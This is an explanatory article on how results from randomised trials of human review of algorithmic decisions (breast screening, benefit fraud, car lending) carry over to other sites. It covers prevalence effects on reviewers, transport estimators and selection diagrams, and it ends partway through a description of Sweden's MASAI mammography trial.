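# Applying the results of human-review trials to other sites, populations and reviewers

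## What a trial of human review measures and why the answer depends on the setting

Hospitals, benefit offices and lenders often let software make the first judgement on a case, such as whether a mammogram shows signs of cancer or a benefit claim looks fraudulent. People then check some or all of the software's output. Checking takes staff time and adds mistakes of its own, so the organisations want to know how many errors it prevents. A human-review trial measures this by randomly assigning cases to more or less human checking, then comparing the errors that remain in each group.

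A programme that has not run a trial has to rely on a result from one that has. In statistics, transport means using a trial's result to estimate the effect in a target setting, which may be another hospital, population or programme. Even a well-run trial can give a poor estimate for the target setting, because the effect it measures depends partly on where it ran.

### What a trial randomises

Under full review, a person looks at every case, regardless of the algorithm's decision. Under reduced review, a person looks at only some cases, typically those with a score above a set threshold, or one person reviews cases that two people used to review. Without review, the algorithm's decision stands. A trial compares two or more of these arrangements, one of which, the comparator, is normally the existing practice.

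In breast screening programmes with double reading, for example, two people judge each mammogram and send disagreements to a third person or a panel. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, groups the ways of adding AI to double reading into three types. AI can act as an independent second reader, it can triage examinations so that its score determines how many people read each one (the Swedish MASAI trial tested this), or it can mark the image while people still make the whole decision. Marking the image does not change the amount of human review.

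*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) reports a lending trial with a no-human arm. A large American car lender introduced automated underwriting in 2013 and ran it alongside its human underwriters, with each application having a 50% chance of going to the machine. About 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to some 140,000 loans. The human underwriters' loans earned a 26.4% profit. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, and their default rate was 1.6 points lower. The count of errors is incomplete because nobody can observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

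Other experiments randomise the reviewer's freedom to act. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a credit-scoring company and gave a randomly chosen half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting the machine's score.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce must come from the difference in treatment. This gives the trial internal validity. External validity is whether the same difference would appear elsewhere, and the car-loan trial shows why it might not. The lender placed restrictions on high-risk borrowers whose loan exceeded 125% of the car's value, so an underwriter who wanted to win the deal had a reason to favour risky borrowers just below that cutoff. For loans in that narrow band, the machine's default rate at 36 months was 8 percentage points lower than the human underwriters'.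 In the journal version of *Rise of the Machines*, human and machine underwriters performed about equally on simple, low-risk loans, and human performance declined as loans became riskier and more complex. A lender with simple loans and no such cutoff would have little reason to expect the trial's headline gain. Loan complexity and staff incentives are effect modifiers, which are features of cases, reviewers or sites that change the size of the effect.

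### Counting the errors

Four quantities describe most of what such a trial measures. Prevalence is the share of cases that have the condition or involve fraud. Sensitivity is the share of those true cases that the algorithm flags, and specificity is the share of the remaining cases that it clears. A true case that the algorithm clears is a miss, or false negative, and any other case that it flags is a false alarm, or false positive. The fourth quantity is the share of the algorithm's misses that reviewers catch. It usually differs from the share of all true cases that they would find working alone, because the cases the algorithm misses may also be hard for people.

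Review value is the number of errors that human review prevents per 1,000 cases, set against the false alarms and cost it adds. For review of the cases that the algorithm has cleared, two lines of arithmetic give the main terms:

Errors prevented per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × share of the algorithm's misses that the reviewer catches

False alarms added per 1,000 cases = 1,000 × (1 − prevalence) × specificity × share of correctly cleared cases that the reviewer wrongly flags

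An invented benefits agency uses an algorithm with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Fraud occurs in 2% of claims, so 1,000 claims contain 20 frauds, of which the algorithm misses 4. Reviewers catch half of those, preventing 2 errors. The algorithm also correctly clears 931 honest claims, and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of them, adding about 9.3 false alarms. If the same algorithm and staff handled a benefit where fraud occurs in 0.2% of claims, the false alarms would barely change, but the errors prevented would fall from 2 to 0.2 per 1,000 claims. Weaker reviewers, who catch only a quarter of the frauds the algorithm misses, would prevent half as many errors in either setting.

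| Prevalence | Reviewer catch rate | Errors prevented per 1,000 | False alarms added per 1,000 | False alarms per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5 | 2 | 9.3 | 4.7 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 9.5 | 47 |
| 0.2% | 0.25 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 95 |

Review also takes more labour when fraud is rarer. The better reviewers read about 470 cleared claims for every error they prevent when fraud is at 2%, and about 4,700 when it is at 0.2%. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm missed frauds and wrongful accusations do, which these figures don't measure.

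The negative predictive value, a common statistic, is the share of cleared cases that are truly harmless. When harmful cases are rare, it can be high even if an algorithm misses many of them. In the invented agency, the algorithm misses one fraud in five, yet its negative predictive value is 99.6% when fraud occurs in 2% of claims and 99.96% when fraud occurs in 0.2%. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, warns against relying on a negative AI result alone to exclude a significant finding.

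The formula leaves out the cases that the algorithm flags. In the first version of the example, the algorithm flags 16 frauds and 49 honest claimants. Reviewers who check those flags can spare some of the honest claimants an accusation, but they may also release some of the frauds. A trial that withdraws review from both flagged and cleared cases measures the sum of review's effects on the two groups.

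### Why changing the prevalence alone can mislead

Experiments on human reviewers give good reason to doubt that sensitivity, specificity and catch rate stay the same when prevalence changes. The formula may therefore give the wrong answer for a new setting if we replace only the prevalence and keep the trial's values for the other terms. Formal statistical adjustment for differences between populations is a related but more careful method.

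Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 mammograms with known answers, 50 of them showing cancer, into the routine work of a hospital screening service over nine months. They did this slowly enough that cancer prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance.

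The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, because one was clinical work and the other was an experiment that everybody knew to be one. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, which is a fair point but doesn't settle the question. However, controlled laboratory work also found more misses at lower prevalence. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises an earlier experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

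Psychologists separate two possible causes with a pair of measures. Writing H for the share of true targets that a person reports, F for the share of harmless images that the person wrongly reports, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, they define

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else, and the criterion, c, measures reluctance to answer "yes". In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted strongly towards "no" (a standardised difference of 1.80) and d′ did not reliably change, so people see as well as before but demand more evidence. The pooled rates from the mammogram experiment give a c that rises at low prevalence from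 about −0.28 to 0.16, as this account predicts, but d′ also drops, from about 1.8 to 1.4. With only 50 cancers, the drop in d′ may be chance, or it may reflect the difference between a clinic and a laboratory.

How much of this applies in a working office depends on whether reviewers find out if their decisions were right. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in experiments that told people after each case whether they had been right, and they suggest that such experiments overstate the effect for workplaces without that feedback. They also found signs of publication bias, as smaller studies reported more extreme shifts.

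Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested the role of feedback. They asked 25 novices and 21 people who review blood smears at work to pick out abnormal cells, and lowered the share of abnormal cells from 50% to 20% partway through without announcing it. Both groups became more cautious when they received feedback, though the professionals did so less. Without feedback, neither group shifted significantly. Lyu and colleagues note that knowing the base rate can produce the same caution, which would explain why radiologists in a screening clinic show it without feedback.

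So the direction of the error is hard to predict from outside. Staff who know that fraud is rare in the new benefit may catch fewer of the frauds the algorithm misses than the trial's reviewers did, but may also wrongly flag fewer honest claimants. Staff who move from a high-fraud benefit and never learn how their decisions turned out may review cases exactly as before, in which case the shortcut does no harm in this respect.

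The algorithm's sorting changes how rare targets are among the cases a reviewer sees. In the invented agency, fraud makes up 2% of all claims, but a quarter of the flagged pile (16 of 65) and about 0.4% of the cleared pile (4 of 935). When overall fraud falls to 0.2%, or one claim in 500, the cleared pile holds one fraud in roughly 2,400 claims.

Adding reviewers does not reliably help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells and missed 51.1% of the abnormal ones when these were 10% of the images. Majority votes did slightly worse than individuals. A majority of three independent people, each right with probability p, is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is smaller than p whenever p is below one half. If every student had been right on 48.9%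 of abnormal cells, a majority of three would have been right on 48.4%. Changing what reviewers practise on worked better. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept abnormal cells at 20% of the real workload but raised their share of the practice images, which gave feedback, from 20% to 50%. This reduced misses.

The mix of easy and hard cases can also change. Suppose that the invented agency's algorithm catches 95% of claimants with undeclared wages, which appear in tax records, and 35% of claimants with an undeclared partner. If three quarters of the frauds concern wages, its overall sensitivity is 0.8. If three quarters concern partners, its sensitivity is 0.5, with the same software and the same prevalence. The algorithm then misses 10 frauds per 1,000 claims instead of 4, so human reviewers could catch far more, provided that they can spot an undeclared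 partner.

### Four things that differ between settings

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, trace such failures back to 1961, when the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease failed on data from outside its own site. They define a site as a location in time as well as space, so the same hospital a few years later counts as a new one. Settings for human-review trials differ mainly in prevalence and case mix, the reviewers, the algorithm version and equipment, and the workflow and comparator. The result of each case in the following sections, most of them from medical screening and one from the courts, depends on one or more of these.

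Prevalence and case mix enter the formula directly, and they also determine how much work an algorithm can take over from people. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that the share of chest X-rays that studies let software handle without a human ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, depending largely on whether the sample came from general screening or a higher-risk group.

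A new algorithm release, a different threshold or a new scanner can change sensitivity or specificity. Lasko and colleagues point out that a powerful model can detect which machine took an X-ray and use that for prediction, a pattern that may be meaningless at another hospital. The definition of a true case can also change. A widely used sepsis prediction model did worse in an outside evaluation, at least partly because the evaluators defined sepsis more carefully.

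The catch rate and the rate of wrongful flags depend on who the reviewers are. In the chest X-ray review, radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the type of disease. The same reviewers also change as they get used to an algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) splits the effect of showing people an algorithm's advice into parts. The immediate effect is the effect of receiving the advice for the first time. The habituation effect is the further change once a person has received it on every earlier case. Together they add up to the global effect of deploying the algorithm everywhere. A separate skilling effect is the change when someone who has grown used to the advice loses it.

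The parts can have opposite signs. Advice that helps at first may do harm later if people start to accept it without checking, and a trial that ends early would miss the reversal. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithm assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour. They also modelled three patterns of adaptation. In all three, randomising case by case, so that the same person works sometimes with the algorithm and sometimes without it, gave biased estimates because exposure on one case affects decisions on the next. Those trials vary the advice and leave the decision to a human, but the lesson also applies to the catch rate of anyone who checks software for years.

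The workflow and comparator determine which difference a trial measures. In the invented agency with fraud at 2% of claims, one reviewer prevents 2 errors per 1,000 claims. If a second reviewer catches 30% of the errors the first misses, the second prevents another 0.6. A trial that goes from two reviewers to one therefore measures an increase of 0.6 errors per 1,000, whereas an office removing its only reviewer could expect an increase of 2.

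The order of the steps also matters. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and compares reviewing only AI-flagged cases with a combined approach that adds ordinary review of unflagged ones. With a lower detection rate for the software, 17 jurisdictions reached the target under AI-only review and 25 under the combined approach. When reviewers corrected 60% of real flagged errors instead of 80%, the counts were 17 and 24. Failed corrections reduce the combined approach's results more than missed flags do because an unflagged case can still come up for ordinary review, while a flagged case is not reviewed again.

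## Methods for carrying a trial result to another population

Administrators usually judge informally whether another programme's trial applies to their own. In *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) object that nobody can tell how well such judgements perform, and they describe statistical methods that replace part of this judgement. The methods need complete records from the trial (each case's features, trial arm and outcome), but only the case features from the target setting. Epidemiologists and statisticians developed them for medical treatments, so to apply them to human review we treat the case as the patient and the review as the treatment.

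Suppose the invented benefits agency runs a trial on 40,000 claims, half of them new and half renewals. A random draw decides whether staff check each claim after the algorithm handles it, and auditors later count the remaining errors.

| Claim type | Claims in each arm | Errors left without review | Errors left with review | Errors prevented per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 10,000 | 100 | 40 | 6 |
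| Renewal | 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 20,000 | 120 | 50 | 3.5 |

A neighbouring agency wants to know how many errors review would prevent in its own claims, of which 10% are new and 90% are renewals. If review prevents errors there at the same rates as in the trial, 6 per 1,000 new claims and 1 per 1,000 renewals, it will prevent 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 errors per 1,000 claims. The trial's overall figure of 3.5 is more than twice that.

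In the usual notation, Y(1) is the outcome a claim would have with review (1 for an error, 0 for none) and Y(0) is its outcome without review. Statisticians call these potential outcomes because each claim is either reviewed or not, so only one of them is observed. S is 1 for claims in the trial and 0 for claims in the target setting. The trial estimates E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = 1], the average number of errors that review prevents per claim in the trial. To apply the result to the target setting, we need E[Y(0) − Y(1) | S = 0], the same average over the target setting's claims.

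The two averages differ when some feature changes the effect of review and is more common in one setting than the other. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) makes the same point about trials in general, that an unrepresentative sample biases the answer only if the chance of being in the study is related to the size of the effect. If the neighbour had as many new claims as renewals, or if review prevented the same number of errors in both kinds of claim, 3.5 would carry over unchanged.

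### What has to hold in both settings

Randomisation makes the comparison valid within the trial. Applying the result elsewhere requires further assumptions, and each can fail for ordinary reasons in a review programme.

Carrying a trial result to another agency assumes that "review" means the same thing in both places. This assumption fails if the trial's reviewers had ten minutes per claim and access to tax records, while the neighbouring agency's reviewers have two minutes and the claim form. Degtiar and Rose's version of the assumption also rules out effects that depend on how many cases receive the treatment. This matters because staff who check half the claims in a trial may do worse when they have to check all of them. Taking part in the trial must not itself change the outcome either, so the assumption would fail if reviewers worked harder because researchers were watching. It would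 also fail if auditors counted errors differently in the two agencies.

Under each arrangement, claims with the same measured features must also have the same average outcomes in the trial as in the target. This means that no unmeasured effect modifier may differ between the settings. Suppose that most frauds in the trial agency concern undeclared wages, which reviewers can look up, while most in the neighbouring agency concern undeclared partners, which they can't. Adjusting for claim type doesn't remove this difference, and nobody can adjust for the type of a fraud that hasn't been discovered.

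Dahabreh and colleagues call this a strong assumption that the data cannot test. A partial check is possible when the target population has outcome data under one of the arrangements. If the neighbour already reviews everything, adjusting the trial's reviewed arm to the neighbour's mix of claims gives a prediction of 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 remaining errors per 1,000. If the rate in the neighbour's own audits is 3 per 1,000, the two sites differ in some unmeasured way. A rate of 1.3 would be reassuring but not conclusive, because an unmeasured difference might affect only outcomes without review.

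Finally, the trial has to include every type of case that the target handles. If the trial agency took only online claims and 15% of the neighbour's claims arrive on paper, the trial provides no evidence about paper claims. A regression model will still produce an estimate for them by extrapolating. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend applying the trial's entry rules to the target, so that a trial limited to patients under 85 gives an estimate only for patients under 85 in the target population. The neighbour would then have an estimate for its online claims and would need another study for the rest.

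### Three ways to compute the target effect

Standardisation starts from the outcomes. The analyst estimates the error rate for each type of claim in each arm of the trial, then averages those rates using the target's mix of claims. Without review, the neighbour's rate would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 errors per 1,000. With review it would be 1.3, and the difference is 1.5. For any arrangement a, the general formula is

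E[Y(a) | S = 0] = E[ E(Y | X, S = 1, A = a) | S = 0 ]

where X stands for the measured case features and A for the arm. The inner average comes from the trial and the outer one runs over the target's cases. With two claim types this takes a few lines of arithmetic, but with twenty features many combinations contain no trial cases at all, so analysts fit a regression model in each arm and average its predictions over the target's cases.

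Weighting starts from the question of where a case comes from. The analyst pools the 40,000 trial claims with, say, 40,000 of the neighbour's claims and finds the odds that a claim of each type belongs to the neighbour. For new claims the odds are 4,000 to 20,000, or 0.2, and for renewals they are 36,000 to 20,000, or 1.8. Each trial claim then counts in proportion to its odds. Without review, the weighted error rate is

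(100 × 0.2 + 20 × 1.8) / (10,000 × 0.2 + 10,000 × 1.8) = 56 / 20,000 = 2.8 per 1,000

and the same sum for the reviewed arm gives 1.3. With many features, a model such as logistic regression estimates p(X), the probability that a pooled case with features X comes from the trial, and the weight is [1 − p(X)] / p(X), divided by the probability of being assigned to that arm. When the target population includes the trial's own cases, the weight is one over the probability of being in the trial, the form that Degtiar and Rose call the most common. They also note a practical shortcut from Cole and Stuart's 2010 work on a trial called ACTG 320: a table showing how features combine in the target population can replace individual records.

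Standardisation relies on a correct outcome model, and weighting relies on a correct model of trial participation. A "doubly robust" estimator combines both models and gives the right answer in large samples if either is correct. It adds the weighted average of the outcome model's errors in the trial to the standardised prediction.

Suppose that an outcome model ignores claim type and predicts 6 errors per 1,000 for every unreviewed claim. The standardised figure for the neighbour is then 6, which is far too high. In the trial, the model's predictions are 4 too low for new claims and 4 too high for renewals. Weighted to the neighbour's mix, the average correction is 0.1 × 4 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.2, and 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, the right answer. If instead the outcome model is correct but the weights are wrong, the model's mistakes average zero within each claim type, so the correction also averages zero.

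Dahabreh and colleagues compared the estimators in simulations where they knew the true effect. When the trial had 200 participants from a population of 2,000, and selection into it depended strongly on a feature that changed the effect, the unadjusted trial result was off by 0.77, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the random noise in the outcome. The adjusted estimates had little or no bias, but their variance ranged from 0.08 for standardisation, through 0.15 to 0.26 for the combined estimators, to 1.13 for weighting. Weighting without rescaling the weights to a fixed total, which they advise against, had a variance of 4.45. Every model in these simulations was correctly specified, so all the methods look better here than they would in practice.

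The estimators were also applied to a trial of heart surgery in which some eligible patients had refused randomisation. Among the 731 randomised patients in the analysis, the risk of death within ten years was 3.0 percentage points lower with surgery (95% interval, 8.7 lower to 2.7 higher). For the 955 who had refused, the adjusted estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points lower, and all their intervals included zero. The adjustment changed little because the two groups had similar measured characteristics.

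Adjustment can also leave much less information than the size of the trial suggests. In the invented trial, the 95% interval around 3.5 runs from about 2.2 to 4.8. The interval around the neighbour's 1.5 runs from about 0.5 to 2.5, which is wider relative to its estimate because that estimate depends mostly on renewals, which account for only 30 of the trial's 170 errors. Extreme weights are a sign of a worse form of this problem, in which a few unusual trial cases represent a large part of the target.

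A summary score of similarity doesn't show whether adjustment matters. Degtiar and Rose describe an index by Elizabeth Tipton that compares how trial and target cases are spread over the estimated probabilities of being in the trial. It runs from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.9 indicates that a result generalises well. The two invented agencies score √(0.5 × 0.1) + √(0.5 × 0.9) = 0.89, just below that level, yet the effect in one is less than half that in the other. This can happen because the index measures how much the cases overlap, not how strongly a feature changes the effect.

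### Selection diagrams

The calculations above leave open which features to adjust for, and comparing the features of two populations doesn't settle it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain why with a trial in Los Angeles whose result somebody wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the answer for New York comes from their transport formula:

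P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every value of z

This is standardisation in another notation. The expression do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, as in a trial, instead of observing who gets it. The feature z is age, and the asterisk marks the target population.

Now suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency does not affect the outcome, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New York's proficiency scores differ because New Yorkers learn the language younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the trial's result carries over unchanged and reweighting by proficiency would introduce an error. If the scores differ because New Yorkers are older, the result needs some adjustment. The proficiency data look the same in both cases, so choosing the right formula requires knowing what causes the difference.

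In a review programme, the algorithm's risk score is a convenient proxy for case difficulty because every case has one. Reweighting trial results by score is reasonable if the neighbouring site's claims score lower because they are simpler. But if that site runs a release of the algorithm that gives the same claims lower scores, reweighting treats ordinary claims as easy ones.

A selection diagram is an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, to which the analyst adds a square marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving out a marker means assuming that the variable's mechanism is the same in both settings. In the Los Angeles example, the marker points at age and not at the outcome.

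The transport formula applies if the measured features, all of them fixed before treatment, block every route from the markers to the outcome once the treatment is set. A marker that points only at the treatment can be ignored. For example, it doesn't matter if the two agencies used to send different kinds of claims to review, because randomisation replaces their way of choosing claims. A marker that points directly at the outcome means the trial result can't be carried over, and the effect in the target can be found only if the target's own data are enough to estimate it without a trial. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) addresses how to decide, for any such diagram, whether the populations share enough to permit transfer.

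Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that placing the markers takes more knowledge than drawing a causal diagram for one population. They also assume that any variable may change the effect of any other, so an analyst who can defend a simpler relationship may be able to transport results that their rules do not cover.

### Reviewers, software and workflow

Claim type varies within the trial, so analysts can use the trial to estimate how the effect changes with it. Most of the differences between one agency's review and another's don't vary within a trial, because a trial at one site typically has one software release, one workflow and one group of staff. If the analyst adds "which agency's staff reviewed the claim" to the list of features, every trial claim has one value and every target claim has the other. No trial claim then matches any target claim on that feature, so the odds used for weighting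 are infinite and the regression cannot estimate how the effect changes with it. Degtiar and Rose state the general rule that the adjustment features cannot include those that separate the trial from the target, such as hospital type when the trial took place in teaching hospitals and the target is community clinics.

In practice the analyst leaves the feature out, which amounts to assuming that it doesn't matter. If the neighbour's staff catch as many errors as the trial's staff on the same type of claim, review prevents 1.5 errors per 1,000. If they catch half as many, it prevents 0.75. Both possibilities are consistent with the trial's data, because the neighbour's staff took no part in the trial. Pearl and Bareinboim define transport as impossible when, as here, two models agree on all the available data but disagree about the target. Adding another 40,000 claims at the trial agency would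 narrow the interval around 1.5 but would not help the analyst choose between 1.5 and 0.75.

A trial can partly account for differences between reviewers by recording who reviewed each claim and assigning claims to reviewers at random. The analyst can then see whether experienced staff catch more errors than newer staff, and adjust for experience as for any other feature. The sample size for that comparison is the number of reviewers, which may be only fifteen in a single office. If all of them have at least five years' experience, the trial provides no data on trainees.

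Another way is to measure the variable through which the sites differ. Suppose reviewers at the two agencies are equally good but spend different amounts of time on each claim, and both agencies log the minutes. Pearl and Bareinboim's formula for a variable that lies between treatment and outcome then applies. It replaces P\*(z) with P\*(z | do(x)), the distribution of minutes that the target agency's reviewers would spend if review were in place. The formula breaks down if something unmeasured affects both the minutes and the errors. The difficulty of the claim probably does, because difficult claims take longer. The trial's two-minute reviews would then mostly show what happens to easy claims, while the target agency wants to know what happens when hurried staff spend two minutes on hard ones. Randomising the time allowed per claim would solve this, and few agencies would object on ethical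 grounds.

When a trial runs at many sites, researchers can compare the effect across sites with different staff and workflows, which a single-site trial doesn't allow. They can then use the variation between sites to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which the effect at a new site is likely to fall.

### Ratios and differences

So far the effect has been expressed as a difference, the number of errors prevented per 1,000 cases. The same trial's effect can also be expressed as a ratio, the proportion of errors that review prevents. Which is more likely to carry over depends on what differs between the settings.

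When reviewers check cases the algorithm has cleared, the difference depends on prevalence, sensitivity and the reviewers' catch rate, while the ratio equals the catch rate. If fraud is rarer in the target population and nothing else changes, the difference shrinks but the ratio stays the same. A programme that knows how many errors its algorithm would leave can multiply that number by the trial's ratio to estimate how many reviewers would catch.

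In the example with two kinds of claim, review prevents 70 of 120 errors in the trial, or 58%. Applying 58% to the neighbour's 2.8 errors per 1,000 gives 1.6 prevented, which is much closer to the correct 1.5 than 3.5 is. The estimate is slightly high because reviewers catch 60% of the errors in new claims but only 50% of those in renewals, where most of the neighbour's errors occur.

Ratios are not always the better measure to carry over. When two settings have different error rates without review and review has some effect, the ratio and the difference cannot both be the same in the two settings, so treating either as constant assumes something about how review works. The catch rate may also depend on prevalence, as the experiment with inserted mammograms suggested, and a ratio measured where true cases are common would then be wrong where they are rare. The ratio also does not help with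 false alarms, which barely change when fraud becomes rarer.

The choice between a difference and a ratio also affects how much the analyst has to assume. Dahabreh and colleagues show that analysts can estimate the difference in error rates in the target population by assuming only that, among cases with the same features, the difference is the same there as in the trial. That assumption isn't enough to estimate the target's error rates with and without review, and a ratio requires both.

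### Sensitivity analysis for what nobody measured

The assumption about unmeasured modifiers can't be tested, so the usual advice is to work out how badly it would have to fail to change the decision. This is easier when the trial recorded the modifier but the target data don't include it. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* gives simple methods for this case, covering differences in a linear model, more complex models, and ratios.

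Suppose that 20% of the trial's renewals came from self-employed people, and that review prevented 3 errors per 1,000 among them and 0.5 per 1,000 among the rest, for an average of 1. The neighbour doesn't record self-employment, but if self-employed people make up a share p of its renewals, review prevents 0.5 + 2.5p errors per 1,000 renewals. Staff there are confident that p lies between 5% and 50%, so the effect over all claims lies between about 1.2 and 2.2 per 1,000. The neighbour would need to find out the true share if its cut-off for keeping review were 2, but not if it were 1.

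When neither setting has recorded the modifier, the analyst has to make an assumption about its effects. Dahabreh and colleagues refer to a companion paper whose method requires little knowledge of the missing variable. The analyst supposes that, among cases with the same measured features, outcomes in the target setting differ from those in the trial by a stated amount, corrects the estimate by that amount, and repeats this for a range of amounts.

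For review, it is often more natural to state the gap as a proportion. If the neighbour's reviewers catch a fraction k of the errors that the trial's reviewers would catch on the same claims, review prevents 1.5 × k errors per 1,000, which is below 1 when k is less than two thirds. The neighbour can then ask whether its staff could plausibly be a third less effective. It can't learn this from the trial, but it might by slipping a few hundred claims with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work.

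The interval from 0.5 to 2.5 around the neighbour's estimate reflects sampling error but assumes k = 1. The range should also allow for uncertainty about k. An analyst unwilling to assume any values for k can compute bounds, the lowest and highest effects consistent with the data, though these may be too wide to guide a decision.

### Telling patients from sites in the TOPCAT trial

TOPCAT tested a drug, not human review of an algorithm, but a reanalysis of it shows how these methods can help separate differences in cases from differences between sites. The 3,445 participants had a form of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood, and they received either spironolactone or a placebo. Overall, the drug did not significantly reduce the main outcome, a combination of cardiovascular death, aborted cardiac arrest and hospital admission for heart failure. The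 drug did reduce this outcome in the Americas (hazard ratio 0.82, 95% interval 0.69 to 0.98) but not in Russia and Georgia (1.10, 0.79 to 1.51). Researchers later found that about 30% of the Russian participants who reported taking spironolactone had no trace of its breakdown product, compared with about 3% in the Americas.

Berkowitz, Rudolph and Basu, in *Detecting Anomalies Among Practice Sites Within Multicenter Trials*, asked whether patients' characteristics could explain the gap between the results in the Americas and those in Russia and Georgia. They used a doubly robust estimator to predict, from the Americas results, the expected results for the 1,678 patients in Russia and Georgia, given twelve features such as age, blood pressure and kidney function.

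| Main outcome within 36 months, Russia and Georgia | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 26.8% | 6.4% |
| Spironolactone | 16.0% | 6.5% |

The mismatch was much larger than expected by chance (P < 0.001), and adding more patient features did not remove it. The conventional test for a difference in the drug's effect between regions had found nothing significant (P = 0.12 for the main outcome and 0.20 for deaths).

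Berkowitz and colleagues conclude that transport methods may detect anomalies better than the standard test. The comparison is somewhat indirect, because the standard test compares the drug's effects and their method compares event rates. Much of the mismatch is in the placebo group, whose event rate was a quarter of the expected one. Patients skipping spironolactone cannot explain that low rate, but it could be explained by sites enrolling people without real heart failure or failing to record events, or by some unmeasured feature of the patients. Berkowitz and colleagues accept this last possibility and say that a mismatch should only prompt further investigation.

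The method was also tested on ACCORD BP, a trial of blood pressure treatment in 4,733 people with diabetes, to check that it doesn't flag a mismatch everywhere. Three of the trial's seven clinical networks were picked at random, and their results were predicted from the other four. The expected rates of the main outcome were 9.0% with standard treatment and 8.3% with intensive treatment. The observed rates were 7.4% and 7.7%, and the tests found no significant mismatch (P = 0.21 and 0.17). This is reassuring, but it is one result from a trial in which nobody suspected a problem. Some analyses of the TOPCAT data, including *Distinct implications of body mass index in different subgroups of nonobese patients* and *Weight Change and Mortality Risk in Heart Failure With Preserved Ejection Fraction*, leave out the Russian and Georgian patients altogether.

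A human-review trial with two or more sites could run the same calculation, provided that auditors establish the true outcome of cases in both arms. Checking each arm separately would help to locate the cause of a mismatch. No reviewer touches the cases in an arm without review, so a mismatch there points to the cases, the software or the auditing. If only the reviewed arm has a mismatch, the likelier causes are the reviewers and their working conditions.

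## The Swedish MASAI trial of AI-supported mammogram reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, was a very large randomised test of reduced human review in breast screening. It compared standard double reading with an arrangement in which software decided which mammograms needed a second radiologist. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Kristina Lång, the Lund breast radiologist who led the trial, predicts that the method will have an impact in countries that use mammography screening. Her prediction depends on how well a result from one part of Sweden carries over to other programmes.

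### How the reading worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 106,106 women came for screening in Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg, and 172 of them opted out of the trial. Once each of the other 105,934 women had been examined, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned her to AI-supported reading or to double reading without AI. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew the assignment, but the radiologists did.

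In the AI group, the program Transpara (version 1.7.0, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical) gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. The company had calibrated the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes what happened to examinations with each score.

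| Risk score | Radiologists reading | Suspicious areas marked | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 (low) | One | No | Read as usual |
| 8–9 (intermediate) | One | Yes | Read as usual |
| 10 (high) | Two | Yes | Read as usual |
| 10, in the top 1% (unrounded score of 9.8 or more) | Two | Yes | Recall unless clearly a false alarm |

Radiologists saw the score from the start, read the images without the marks, and then switched the marks on. The designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, and expected the prevalence effect described earlier to reduce false alarms on low-scoring images and misses on high-scoring ones.

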